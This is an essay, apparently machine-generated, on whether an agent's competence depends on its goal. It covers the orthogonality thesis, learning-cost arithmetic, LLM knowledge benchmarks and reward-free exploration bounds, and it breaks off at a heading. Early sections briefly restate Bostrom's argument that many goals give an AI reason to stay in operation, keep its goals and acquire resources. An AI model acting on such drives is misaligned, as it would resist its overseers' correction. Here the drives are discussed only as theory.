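# Objectives whose pursuit needs knowledge a general world model would lack

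## The claim that competence does not depend on the goal

The orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. People who worry about advanced AI use it to argue against the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to share human values simply because it is intelligent. A second claim, goal-independent competence, often accompanies the thesis. It holds that an agent that is good at bringing about one kind of outcome would be about as good at bringing about any other, since understanding the world and planning in it are the same work whatever the goal. This second claim is easier to challenge, because some objectives may need knowledge that an agent would not pick up while learning how the world works in general, and that knowledge may be much harder to get for some objectives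 than for others.

Bostrom (2012) states the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He means that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a machine that cares only about the number of paperclips in existence can be as intelligent as any other. The "more or less" allows for some weak constraints. A very simple system might lack the memory for complex motivations, an agent can only really have a goal if it has the processing power to let that goal steer its decisions, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns which pairings of goal and intelligence are possible, and leaves open how much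 an agent with a given goal would have to learn.

### World model, planner and objective

Much of the appeal of goal-independent competence comes from a standard design with three parts: a world model that predicts how the world responds to actions, an objective function that scores outcomes, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted outcomes score well. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) separates the world model from the objective in its notation. The probability of the next state, p(s′ | s, a, e), depends on the present state s, the action a and the environment e, while the task g enters through a reward function, r_g(s, a). Changing the task therefore does not change p(s′ | s, a, e).

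Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models*, built an agent of this kind for tasks that arrive one after another. Its planner draws a batch of random action sequences, runs each through the learned model and adds up the rewards. It then keeps the best few and draws the next batch from a distribution fitted to them. After a few rounds, the agent carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again. The planner uses the reward function only to add up the rewards, so it can work for a new reward function with the same model and no adaptation. Agents that learn a policy (a direct mapping from situations to actions) cannot share it across tasks in this way, because the policy depends on the rewards of the task it was trained on.

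In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong calls the orthogonality thesis trivially true for an AI with a separate, programmed utility function, because the designer can substitute any function he likes. For other designs, he imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. A human-level AI with goal G could ask the oracle what each available action would lead to, then choose the one that best serves G. Together they would form a superintelligent agent with goal G. The construction is persuasive as far as the oracle's knowledge extends, but it also requires the human-level AI to recognise which outcome best serves G, which is difficult for some goals.

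The case for goal-independent competence rests partly on shared prediction and partly on shared intermediate work. Bostrom argues that a wide range of final goals give an agent reason to stay in operation, keep its goals intact, improve its own thinking, develop technology and acquire resources, though some dispute this. *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, traces such subgoals for an agent that makes paperclips. The agent must get control of matter, explore the universe to find it, build interstellar probes, gather the materials for a probe in one place, and lay rails for the cart that carries the titanium, down to moving a controller upward. An agent that only wanted to hoard resources would face nearly the same list. Most of the thinking goes into working out how to make any probe or factory at all,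 and little into checking the final product. The article grants that an elaborate goal might add something like 5% to the computation, because more of the steps would need checking against it, but argues that a competent agent would simply do the extra computation.

This reasoning assumes that the final goal adds one more "straightforward" target to the end of the chain. If that target is the hard part, the common subgoals may account for much less of the total work.

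### What the exchange of objectives takes for granted

A planner can pursue a new objective without new knowledge only if the model already predicts whatever that objective scores. Zhu notes that a model need not reproduce every detail of reality and captures selected properties that suit its purpose. If an objective depends on a property the model leaves out, the planner has no predictions of that property to guide its search. Liu and colleagues point out a difficulty that can arise even when the model includes the property. In their setting, a new reward function drives the agent into states and actions unlike those it has met before. The agent may then be relying on the part of the model with the least data behind it.

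*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) gives a small-scale example of an objective that needs knowledge the world model lacks. Its planner chooses actions that bring the predicted state close to the goal, as measured in the internal representation of a visual encoder that was not trained for the task. This distance can mislead the planner, because two scenes can look alike even when getting from one to the other takes a lot of travel. The paper's solution is to fit a small adapter to the representation while keeping the encoder and the world model fixed. The adapter learns from successful attempts, in which later observations tend to be nearer to the goal than earlier ones. The new objective therefore did require extra learning, though it was modest. The computer scientist Yann LeCun goes further and proposes adapting the world model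 itself to each task. In the architecture described in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, a configurator module adjusts perception, world model, cost and actor to the task at hand.

A mathematical result might seem to close the gap. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent competent at a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Their method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible subgoals. The agent's first move reveals which one it has the better chance of reaching, and an algorithm can work out the environment's transition probabilities from many such choices. Suppose the agent handles goals of up to n successive steps, and its chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Then the recovered estimate of a transition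 probability P is wrong by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result beyond fully observed environments and to less general agents.

However, the theorem shows that a competent agent must have a world model, whereas goal-independent competence requires that having a world model makes an agent competent. The theorem's goals are also defined over the environment's states and the agent's actions, so it does not cover an objective about something that the list of states omits. Its bound on the model's error is also loose for rare events, relative to their probability. For a flawless agent (δ = 0) with n = 101, the bound limits the error to about 0.07 for a transition with probability one half. For a transition with probability 0.01, it allows an error of 0.014, which is more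 than the probability itself, so a model that treats the event as impossible would still satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues likewise conclude that imperfect agents need only fairly sparse models of the more common transitions. A model that serves ordinary goals well may therefore give little help with an objective that depends on a rare transition.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses a related point to object to the orthogonality thesis itself. It argues that evolved intelligence is value-laden because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. It calls the absolute separation of intelligence from values assumed in stories about superintelligent paperclip makers highly unrealistic. This is plausible as a description of what organisms know. Bostrom himself says that the usefulness of a cognitive ability depends on the agent's goals and situation,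 and gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva digests part of its brain once it has fixed itself to a rock. But it does not follow that high intelligence excludes any particular goal, since agents with different goals may simply learn different things.

### The strong form and the aliens who pay

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*. The weak form is that any tractable goal has a possible agent that pursues it. A goal is tractable if feasible effort is enough to find good actions for it. The strong form, whose slogan is "Goal-directed agents are as tractable as their goals," adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or defective in its self-understanding.

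Yudkowsky tests this claim with a thought experiment in which strange aliens credibly offer a fortune for every paperclip that humans make. Humans would have no special intellectual difficulty with this. They would ask how many paperclips a given policy would produce and how to find a policy that produces many, and they would remember to harvest food in the meantime. Both questions are factual. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake faces the same two questions, so Yudkowsky concludes that it can do at least as well as an equally intelligent agent that works for pay. No one could achieve some other goals for any payment, such as making the number of apples on a table even and odd at once, or steering a cryptographic hash of the state of the universe to zero.

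A hard goal therefore does not refute the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which is only that wanting an outcome adds no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve it. Difficulty that came from having the goal would count against the thesis, for example if an agent could keep pursuing paperclips only if some defect stopped it from noticing that the pursuit was pointless. Yudkowsky limits "tractability" to the search for external actions that achieve external goals, so that the thesis does not become true by definition. He would count it as evidence against orthogonality if an agent had special difficulty ensuring that it kept its goal or designing a successor that shared it.

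The alien test compares different reasons for pursuing the same goal, while goal-independent competence is about the same agent pursuing different goals. An objective can pass the first comparison and fail the second. If the paid humans would need ten years of experiments before they could do anything useful, a machine of equal ability that wanted the same outcome would need them too, and the strong form would still hold. But the same machine might have been ready to make paperclips on the first day, in which case its competence would depend on the goal.

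Armstrong also narrows the thesis before defending it, since he says it is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the wish to be much less efficient, and goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to consult each time. He defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals. Part of his argument pairs any "measurable" goal with a reward signal. In a footnote, he says that measuring a goal raises subtle issues that he will ignore, including the symbol grounding problem (how an internal symbol comes to refer to a thing in the world). Ignoring them is reasonable in an argument about what could exist, but for an agent that has to act on its goal, telling whether the goal has been reached may be a large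 part of the work.

### Three grades of counterexample

The most ambitious claim that a troublesome objective could support is that no capable agent with that goal can exist. Armstrong points out that anyone who claims this must also hold that a being with arbitrarily high intelligence and resources would fail to design an efficient agent with the goal, and that a highly motivated human society with a million years, huge resources and extensive training in AI would fail too. The difficulty of acquiring knowledge hardly supports such a claim, because a million years of research would be enough to acquire almost any of it. A goal that depends on knowledge nobody could obtain is not a counterexample to the strong form either, because it would also be intractable for an agent paid to pursue it, and the strong form does not cover intractable goals.

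A more modest counterexample would be an agent that can exist but remains less competent than agents with other goals, even after it has learned whatever it can use. Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed this possibility in the comments on Arbital. Yudkowsky proposed counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, on which the gap closes entirely as systems grow more sophisticated, and he thought 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high on either standard. He suggested, among other things, that a system's goals may have to shape its behaviour even at fairly low levels of organisation, in which case a more complex goal always requires slightly more work. He did not regard a 5% loss as a disaster. In his toy model, two projects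 race, and the productivity of each varies randomly by a typical factor of two. The project with the 5% disadvantage still wins about 48% of the time.

In the mildest grade, the agent only has to learn more before it can pursue the objective well. This is consistent with both Bostrom's thesis and Yudkowsky's strong form, but it contradicts the claim that competence does not depend on the goal, at least until the agent has finished learning. How much this matters depends on whether the learning takes an afternoon or a century. Most of the plausible candidates belong to this grade, so we need to estimate how long the learning would take.

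### Learning cost

The learning cost of an objective U, for an agent that starts with world model M, is the least extra observation, computation, experiment and practice that brings the agent within a margin ε of the best achievable score on U. This is a working definition for comparing cases, not an established quantity. In symbols:

K(U, M, ε) = min { c(L) : V(M, L) ≥ V* − ε }

L is a course of learning, and c(L) is the amount of resources it uses. V(M, L) is the expected score on U of an agent that starts with M, goes through L and then plans for U. V* is the highest expected score the agent could earn in the actual world through any available course of action, even one it could not know to choose. If no course of learning brings V(M, L) within the margin of V*, the amount of resources required is infinite.

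The definition separates learning cost from difficulty in general. With the even-and-odd apples, every policy scores zero, so the learning cost is also zero because no knowledge would improve the score. With a safe that has an unknown ten-digit combination, practically the whole problem is learning cost. Anyone who has the code can open it in seconds, but a thief without it may need up to ten billion tries. The four ingredients also cannot always replace one another. For example, more computation cannot always stand in for an experiment that nobody has run, so c(L) is closer to a list of separate quantities than to a single number. Learning cost also depends on the margin, since an agent might reach a tolerable score with few resources but need prohibitively many to gain the last few per cent.

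Bostrom gives the standard measure of the benefit of learning, called the value of information. It is the expected value of the best decisions made with a piece of information, minus the expected value of the best decisions made without it. An agent has reason to learn when this difference exceeds the value of what it must give up to learn. Otherwise, it does better to act on what it already knows.

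For any proposed counterexample there are then five things to find out:

- what the agent must know in order to score well;
- how much of that a general world model already supplies;
- how the agent could obtain the rest, whether by calculation, observation, experiment or practice;
- what obtaining it would cost;
- whether anything remains that no amount of learning could supply.

Making paperclips is a useful baseline objective. The agent must know what counts as a paperclip, how to bend wire in quantity and how to get steel. A model that covers human engineering well would already contain nearly all of this knowledge. The agent could learn most of the rest from a few trial runs in a factory, and nothing important seems impossible to learn. The standard example in this literature therefore requires unusually little learning, so the ease of pursuing it is weak evidence about objectives in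 general.

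## Counting the sand on a beach and hashing the state of the universe

Unlike making paperclips, some goals in the same literature depend on facts so particular that no general world model would contain them. Bostrom imagines an artificial mind whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, a small island in the Philippines. He says a machine with such a simple goal would be easier to create than one with human-like values. But a goal that is simple to state can still take a lot of resources to pursue, and some rough arithmetic shows how much this one would take.

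### A beach of 10¹⁵ grains

Assume that the sand forms a single beach 4,000 metres long, 30 metres wide and 1 metre deep, and that the grains are spheres 0.5 millimetres across that fill 60% of the space. The beach then has a volume of 120,000 cubic metres, of which 72,000 are solid. One grain has a volume of π/6 × (0.0005 m)³, or about 6.5 × 10⁻¹¹ cubic metres, so the number of grains is

72,000 / (6.5 × 10⁻¹¹) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵.

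A machine that counted a million grains a second would need about 35 years to count the sand on the beach. A thousand such machines would need less than two weeks, so the agent can shorten the wait by buying more machines, though the total work stays the same.

An agent could do this sum on its first day, without going near the island. The answer would be accurate to within about an order of magnitude, because the count depends on the cube of the grain size. If the grains were 0.25 millimetres across, there would be eight times as many. To do better, the agent has to take measurements, and the first ones take little time. A litre of this sand holds about nine million grains, which the machine can count in nine seconds, so a thousand one-litre samples would take two and a half hours to count. If the number of grains per litre varied by 20% from place to place, the average of the samples would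 be off by about 0.6%. With a good survey of the beach's shape, the agent would know the total to within about 1%.

That still leaves around 10¹³ grains in doubt, and sampling cannot give the exact number. The agent would have to count nearly every grain, which would take decades of machine time instead of hours. It would also have to decide which grains belong to the beach, since waves would carry sand on and off it throughout the count. The machine time needed to learn the number therefore depends almost entirely on the margin of error.

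How much the agent has to learn also depends on what it wants. If it wants to possess the right number, learning that number is the whole task, but if it only wants to carry out the counting, it knows nearly everything it needs before it starts, and the final number is a by-product. Either way, it needs diggers, sensors and storage, which would be useful for many other objectives, but it doesn't need a new theory of sand.

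### Four kinds of missing fact

A general world model lacks the number of grains of sand on the beach because nobody has counted them. It can lack other facts for different reasons, and the reason largely determines what an agent must do to learn them.

| Kind of missing fact | Example | How to get it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded but obscure | The year a small town was founded | Recall or search | Usually seconds to hours |
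| Unrecorded but observable | The number of grains on the beach today | Measurement | From a glance to decades of machine work |
| Lost for good | The number of grains on the beach on a given day in 1500 | Estimation only | No expense gives the exact value |
| Physically unobtainable | The complete quantum state of the universe | No possible measurement | No expense gives the exact value |

A patient person could have counted the grains of sand on a beach in 1500, but nobody did, and the sea has since moved the sand, so it's too late to count them. No observer could ever have measured the state of the universe, for reasons given below. It can be hard to tell whether a fact is lost or just unmeasured. Before climatologists drilled ice cores, the composition of the ancient atmosphere might have seemed lost, but air bubbles in the ice had preserved samples of it.

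The amount of information in a fact is a poor guide to how hard it is to learn. The exact number of grains of sand on the beach, today or in the year 1500, takes only about 50 bits to write down. An agent rewarded for writing down the number for 1500 could therefore succeed by a lucky guess, so the best achievable score is high. But no course of learning would lead the agent to the right number, so the learning cost, as defined earlier, is infinite.

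### Obscure facts inside language models

The nearest thing to a general world model for recorded facts is a large language model, which learns by predicting text and stores what it learns in adjustable numbers called parameters, which have limited capacity. Allen-Zhu (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated from controlled datasets that a model can hold about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more than the contents of English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got about 3.6 bits per parameter by a different method, which included training models on random data with no patterns to generalise from.

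How much a model can store also depends on how often each fact appears in training. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which models stored 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Obscure facts appear rarely in any collection of text, so they probably take more parameters per bit to store than most facts.

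These capacities are more than enough for the text of an encyclopaedia but too small to describe every grain of sand on a beach. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters holds 2 × 10¹² bits. Recording one yes-or-no fact about each grain, such as whether it is heavier than the median grain, would take about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bits, enough to fill more than 500 such models. Any general world model therefore has to leave out nearly all such detail.

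*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) argues that better training cannot fit more facts into the same space, because facts cannot be compressed the way skills can. A skill such as arithmetic is a procedure that covers endless cases, and a better design can store it more compactly. But the founding year of an institution does not follow from anything else. Background knowledge may narrow it to a span of 500 years, but specifying the year still takes about 9 bits.

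Li tested this with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Across 93 models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Newer models did not do significantly better than older ones of the same size. Their scores rose by about 0.13 points a month, whereas Li would have expected 1.3 if facts compressed as well as reasoning does. In the most obscure tier, the typical model got about 8% right and the best got 22–28%, some of it by lucky guesses. Li sorted the questions by which of six successively more capable reference models could answer them, which partly explains why scores track size so neatly. This sorting is less of a problem for the comparison between older and newer models.

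Models sometimes answer wrongly because they fail to retrieve a fact they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could complete the passage leading up to it. The models were then asked ordinary questions about the same facts, in different wordings and in both directions (which band first played at this club, and at which club the band first played). The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts, but could not reliably answer questions about 25–33% of them without first reasoning at length. Such reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not directly recall.

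Li found that reasoning helped most with moderately obscure questions and not at all with the most obscure, as one would expect if the model already stores most Wikipedia facts but not the rarest ones. An agent can recover a stored fact through computation alone, but it has to look elsewhere for a fact it never stored.

Scores on obscure questions have nevertheless risen fast. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 questions that few people could answer offhand, such as how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride basketball team in 2017–18 (the answer is 25). It is a cleaned-up version of OpenAI's SimpleQA, which had included 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. In September 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score without search, 55.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of all questions answered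 correctly with the share correct among those attempted. For the original SimpleQA, Wizwand's *Knowledge Retrieval on SimpleQA* (2026), a second-hand compilation of results, lists the same model at 54% and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 at 74% by February 2026.

Scores on a test of professional knowledge have risen similarly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested models without tools on 6,000 specialist questions in subjects such as law, health and engineering, and the highest accuracy was 39%. In late 2026, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 68%. The newer version is harder because it drops questions that had become too easy, so the true improvement is probably larger than these figures suggest.

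Models vary partly because some are readier to guess. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%, before Epoch added an instruction that encouraged guessing. But an agent with a goal benefits from recognising its ignorance, since it has no reason to look anything up if it mistakes a guess for knowledge. GPT-5 did badly at this in the test by Jackson and colleagues. Of the questions it failed to get right, it answered 81% wrongly instead of declining to answer. On the newer version of the test, Artificial Analysis puts this rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

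### What search adds

Search closes most of the gap for simple questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the start-up Oumi tested the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The summaries were right 85% of the time in the first round and 91% four months later, after Google upgraded the underlying model. Google called the study flawed, partly on the grounds that SimpleQA contains errors. If it does, some of the remaining 9% may be mistakes in the answer key. Oumi also used an AI model to check the answers.

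A model can find a source and still misreport it. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes an experiment with conversations about law, medicine, research and programming, in which web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of false or unsupported claims from about 60% to about 30%. On research questions, errors in the references fell from 38.6% to 7%. Claims that the cited source did not support fell by a smaller proportion, from 83.9% to 29.5%. Newer models have overtaken Claude Opus 4.5, so these rates are probably out of date.

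Other facts are on the web, but a simple query does not find them. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions about such facts. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) explains that BrowseComp's makers wrote questions with short answers that are hard to find and easy to verify, and confirmed that ChatGPT could not solve them at the time, even with browsing. A question typically describes its target indirectly, through several clues. OpenRouter (2026), a service that gives access to many models, ran its own tests in August 2026, in which Claude Opus 5 scored 89.0% with a budget of 25 rounds of search.

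Searching with several agents instead of one raises Claude Opus 4.8's score from 84.3% to 88.5%, according to Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* (2026), a page that collects published scores. The page also lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.2%. These scores may overstate the models' ability, because the questions and answers have been spreading through papers and logs, as *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) warns.

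An objective that depends on one obscure recorded fact is a weak counterexample to goal-independent competence, since an agent with general search skills can usually find the fact within minutes. An objective that depends on many such facts is more demanding. Suppose an agent needs a hundred facts, all correct, and gets each one right 90% of the time. If its errors are independent and it checks nothing, it will succeed about once in 38,000 attempts. It can do much better by comparing sources, but it then has to do this for each of the hundred facts.

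### The hash of everything

A BrowseComp question is manageable because each clue shortens the list of candidates. There are no such clues in Yudkowsky's example on Arbital, where he imagines an agent that wants the SHA-512 hash of a digitised description of the universe's quantum state to be zero as often as possible.

A hash function turns a file of almost any length into a string of fixed length. SHA-512, a public standard, produces 512 bits. It cuts the file into blocks of 1,024 bits and mixes each block in turn into a running 512-bit value, using 80 rounds of additions, rotations and logical operations. The same file always gives the same hash, and an ordinary computer can hash a short file almost instantly. But changing one bit of the file flips about half the bits of the hash, in a pattern that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. The designers meant it to be infeasible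 to find a file that produces a chosen hash. Nobody has proved that they succeeded, but cryptographers know of no method much better than trying one file after another.

The hash behaves like a random draw from 2⁵¹² possibilities, so any given state of the universe has a chance of 2⁻⁵¹², or about 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁵⁵, of hashing to zero. Suppose something had hashed the universe at every Planck time since the Big Bang. The Planck time is about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, a scale at which current physics stops giving clear answers. It would have computed about 8 × 10⁶⁰ hashes so far, and the expected number of zeros among them would be 6 × 10⁻⁹⁴.

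To beat these odds the agent would need to know the state, and it faces several obstacles:

- The agent is part of the universe, so its memory would have to describe everything outside the memory and the memory as well. If the memory holds m bits and the rest of the universe takes r bits to describe, the full description takes m + r bits, which in general will not fit into m.
- Measuring a single quantum system reveals only part of its state and generally disturbs it. The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics rules out making copies of an unknown state in order to measure them instead.
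- Light from very distant regions has not yet arrived, so the agent has no information about them.
- Recording a measurement or a result changes the agent's memory, which changes the state and therefore the hash.

Knowing most of the state would not help. An agent that lacks well over 512 bits of it, which is about as much as a few lines of text contain, has no idea what the hash will be. Write X_π for the state that results from a policy π, and H for the hash. By the agent's own lights, then, every policy has roughly the same chance of success:

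P(H(X_π) = 0) ≈ 2⁻⁵¹².

Since π does not appear on the right-hand side, the planner has no basis for preferring one policy to another. A paperclip maker can see that a plan for 900 paperclips is better than a plan for 800, and can improve a plan step by step. The agent with the hash goal has no reason to prefer building a telescope to sitting still. It could not learn from a near miss either, because a state whose hash is almost zero is no closer to success than any other.

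Still, some course of action might work. Suppose the agent's choices completely determined the resulting state. With 512 independent yes-or-no choices, it would have 2⁵¹² courses of action, each leading to its own hash, and the chance that at least one of them gave zero would be about 63%. The agent's difficulty would then be entirely a lack of knowledge, and its learning cost would be infinite, whereas the learning cost for the even-and-odd apples is zero.

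Even if the agent were given the full state of the universe and perfect predictions of what each action would lead to, it would still have to search for an action that produced a zero. That would take around 2⁵¹², or 1.3 × 10¹⁵⁴, tries, which is about 10¹³³ seconds at 10²¹ tries a second.

### Zeros that computing power can buy

The task becomes routine if the agent only has to hash a file, and only the first k bits of the hash have to be zero. The agent adds a number to the end of the file, computes the hash and looks at the leading bits. If they are not all zero, it tries the next number. Each try succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so on average the agent needs 2ᵏ tries. The chance of at least one success in n tries is

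1 − (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)ⁿ ≈ 1 − exp(−n / 2ᵏ),

which comes to 63% after 2ᵏ tries and 95% after three times as many. At a billion hashes a second, 20 leading zeros take about a millisecond, 40 take 18 minutes, and 60 take about 37 years, which happens to be close to the time needed to count the sand. Bitcoin miners compete at much the same task, using a related function called SHA-256.

For this objective, a general world model gives the agent all the understanding it needs. The hash function is public, the agent can read the file, and engineers already know how to build fast computers. The rest of the learning is pure computation. Ten times as much hardware yields about 3.3 more zeros, and with the same machines a smarter agent will on average finish no sooner. A large quantum computer could in principle use Grover's algorithm to cut the number of steps to roughly 2^(k/2). Finding 60 zeros would then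 take about a billion steps, but finding all 512 would still take around 10⁷⁷.

Intelligence would give the agent a real advantage only if it found a weakness in SHA-512. Mathematical problems often have structure that a clever solver can exploit, but the designers of a hash function try to leave none. Such a weakness would also be useful to anyone who wanted to forge digital signatures, so this objective would hardly be the only one that needs knowledge of it.

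## A learner that explores before it is told its goal

An agent that sets out to count sand knows its goal from the start, so it can limit its learning to what the goal requires. An agent that builds a general world model does much of its learning before it knows what the model will be for, and some of that effort goes to things that turn out not to matter. Theorists of reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn from rewards by trial and error, call this problem reward-free exploration and have worked out how much more experience an agent needs when it doesn't know its objective in advance.

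The problem arises when data is expensive and the goal is undecided. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who wants one robot arm to do dozens of tasks without having to explore again for each one. Another example is a clinical trial whose data researchers later reanalyse for outcomes they did not specify at the start.

### Exploring without rewards, then planning without trials

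*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin et al., 2020) poses the problem in a world simple enough for exact results, with S states and A actions to choose from in each. The state and action determine the probability of each possible next state, but the agent does not know these probabilities at first. An episode lasts H steps (the horizon), and then the agent starts again. A reward function assigns each step a reward between 0 and 1, so the total for an episode is at most H. A policy is good enough if its expected total is within ε of the best possible.

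In the exploration phase, the agent runs through episodes and records which states it reaches, but it receives no rewards. In the planning phase, it is given a reward function, which may be chosen to make the task as hard as possible, and must find a good enough policy from its records alone. The agent's efficiency is measured by how many exploration episodes it needs to do this reliably.

In the method Jin and colleagues propose, the agent makes up its own rewards. For each state and each step, it sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 for everything else, and it learns policies that get there as often as possible. It then runs many episodes, picking one of these policies at random for each, and counts how often each action in each state leads to each next state. If it took an action in some state 200 times and landed in a particular next state 30 times, it estimates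 that probability as 0.15. When it is given the real reward function, the agent plans as if its estimates were correct, and it can reuse the same records for any number of reward functions.

If even the best policy reaches a state only, say, once in a million episodes, the agent cannot learn much about that state. It can safely ignore it, though, because it will hardly ever be there, whatever its goal. This holds only because rewards are capped. The guarantee would not cover an objective that valued a one-in-a-million event a million times as highly as anything else.

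### Where the extra factor of S comes from

An agent that knows its reward function while it explores needs about

SAH² / ε²

episodes. Jin and colleagues proved that an agent that must be ready for any reward function needs at least on the order of

S²AH² / ε².

Suppose there are 1,000 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, and that ε is 0.2, which is 1% of the highest possible total. The first formula gives 10⁸ episodes and the second gives 10¹¹. At one episode a second, the first would take about 3 years and the second about 3,200. The formulas leave out constant factors and logarithms, so the actual figures could be quite different. The important result is the ratio between them, which is roughly S, or 1,000 here.

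To see why there is an extra S, suppose an action leads to any of 1,000 next states with nearly equal probability. If the agent knows which of these states carry a reward, it only needs to estimate the action's average reward. After m trials, the estimate is off by about 1/√m, so the agent can get within 0.1 in about 100 trials. But after those 100 trials, it would still not have seen about 900 of the next states.

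If the agent does not know the reward, it has to allow for one that falls on exactly those states whose probabilities it has overestimated. Its estimate of each probability is off by about 1/√(Sm). For a reward fixed in advance, most of these errors cancel out, but for the most awkward reward they all point the same way and add up to about

S × 1/√(Sm) = √(S/m).

To bring this down to 0.1, the agent needs about 100,000 trials instead of 100.

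Jin and colleagues' proof places many such junctions at the bottom of a branching tree. The agent can walk to any junction, but the reward function may make any one of them the one that matters, so the agent has to learn them all. One factor of S therefore counts the states where the agent has to act, and the other counts the states its actions may lead to. If the agent knows its reward, only the first factor applies.

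In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Du and Ji (2020) rescaled the rewards so that the total for an episode is at most 1. They found that the learner then needs about S²A/ε² episodes. The factor of S remains, but the number of episodes hardly depends on how many steps each one has. The earlier formula includes H² because it allows the total reward to be as large as H.

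That result applies when the same action has the same effects at every step. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) covers worlds whose dynamics change from step to step. It adds an option to wait at the start and makes the probabilities depend on when the agent leaves, which gives the agent about H times as many junctions to learn. The exploration needed rises to S²AH³/ε², which existing algorithms already achieve. With a known reward it is SAH³/ε², so not knowing the reward again multiplies the exploration needed by S.

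### When the goal is one of N

Jin and colleagues' proof requires the agent to be ready for every possible reward, and they left open what would happen with a shorter list. Zhang, Ma and Singla studied an agent that explores once and then has to perform N tasks in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Their algorithm gives every action in every state an optimistic score, which falls as the agent tries that action more often. The agent follows the high scores, so it keeps returning to states it has seldom visited. They showed that the algorithm needs at most about log(N)·H⁵SA/ε² episodes and that any algorithm needs at least about log(N)·H²SA/ε². Both bounds grow in proportion to S, as they do for a single known reward.

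The amount of data needed grows so slowly with N because each extra task only adds another chance for a bad estimate, and that chance falls exponentially as the agent collects data. A modest amount of extra data therefore covers many more tasks. The natural logarithm of N is about 7 for a thousand tasks and 14 for a million, whereas an agent that explored separately for each task would need a thousand or a million times as much data as one task requires.

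This fits the factor of S for unlimited rewards. If each of S = 1,000 states either carries a reward or does not, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible reward functions, or about 10³⁰¹. The natural logarithm of that number is 693, which is close to S. Most of these objectives are arbitrary lists of states that nobody would want to bring about.

Far fewer objectives can be put into words than are possible. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰ strings of fifty words. In a world with a billion states, preparing for every objective that fits into fifty words would multiply the exploration an agent needs by about 460, the natural logarithm of 10²⁰⁰, while preparing for every possible objective would multiply it by a billion. The extra exploration needed when the goal is unknown therefore depends largely on how long a description the goal might need.

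Zhang, Ma and Singla also found that for a single task, their algorithm has the same guarantee as the version that sees rewards throughout. Pursuing rewards while learning may therefore do little to speed up learning. This supports goal-independent competence, since an agent could explore without a particular goal and lose little, as long as the eventual goal comes from a list of reasonable length.

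Ridel and Cohen reduced the exploration needed for such a list to SAH³/ε², which matches the amount for one known reward apart from logarithms. But their guarantee includes a second term, S²AH⁴/ε, which is larger than the first unless ε is below 1/(SH). In the example above, ε would have to be below 0.00005 instead of 0.2. They acknowledge that a gap remains at low accuracy. The bound from Zhang, Ma and Singla has no such term, though it grows faster with H.

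### Worlds too large for a table

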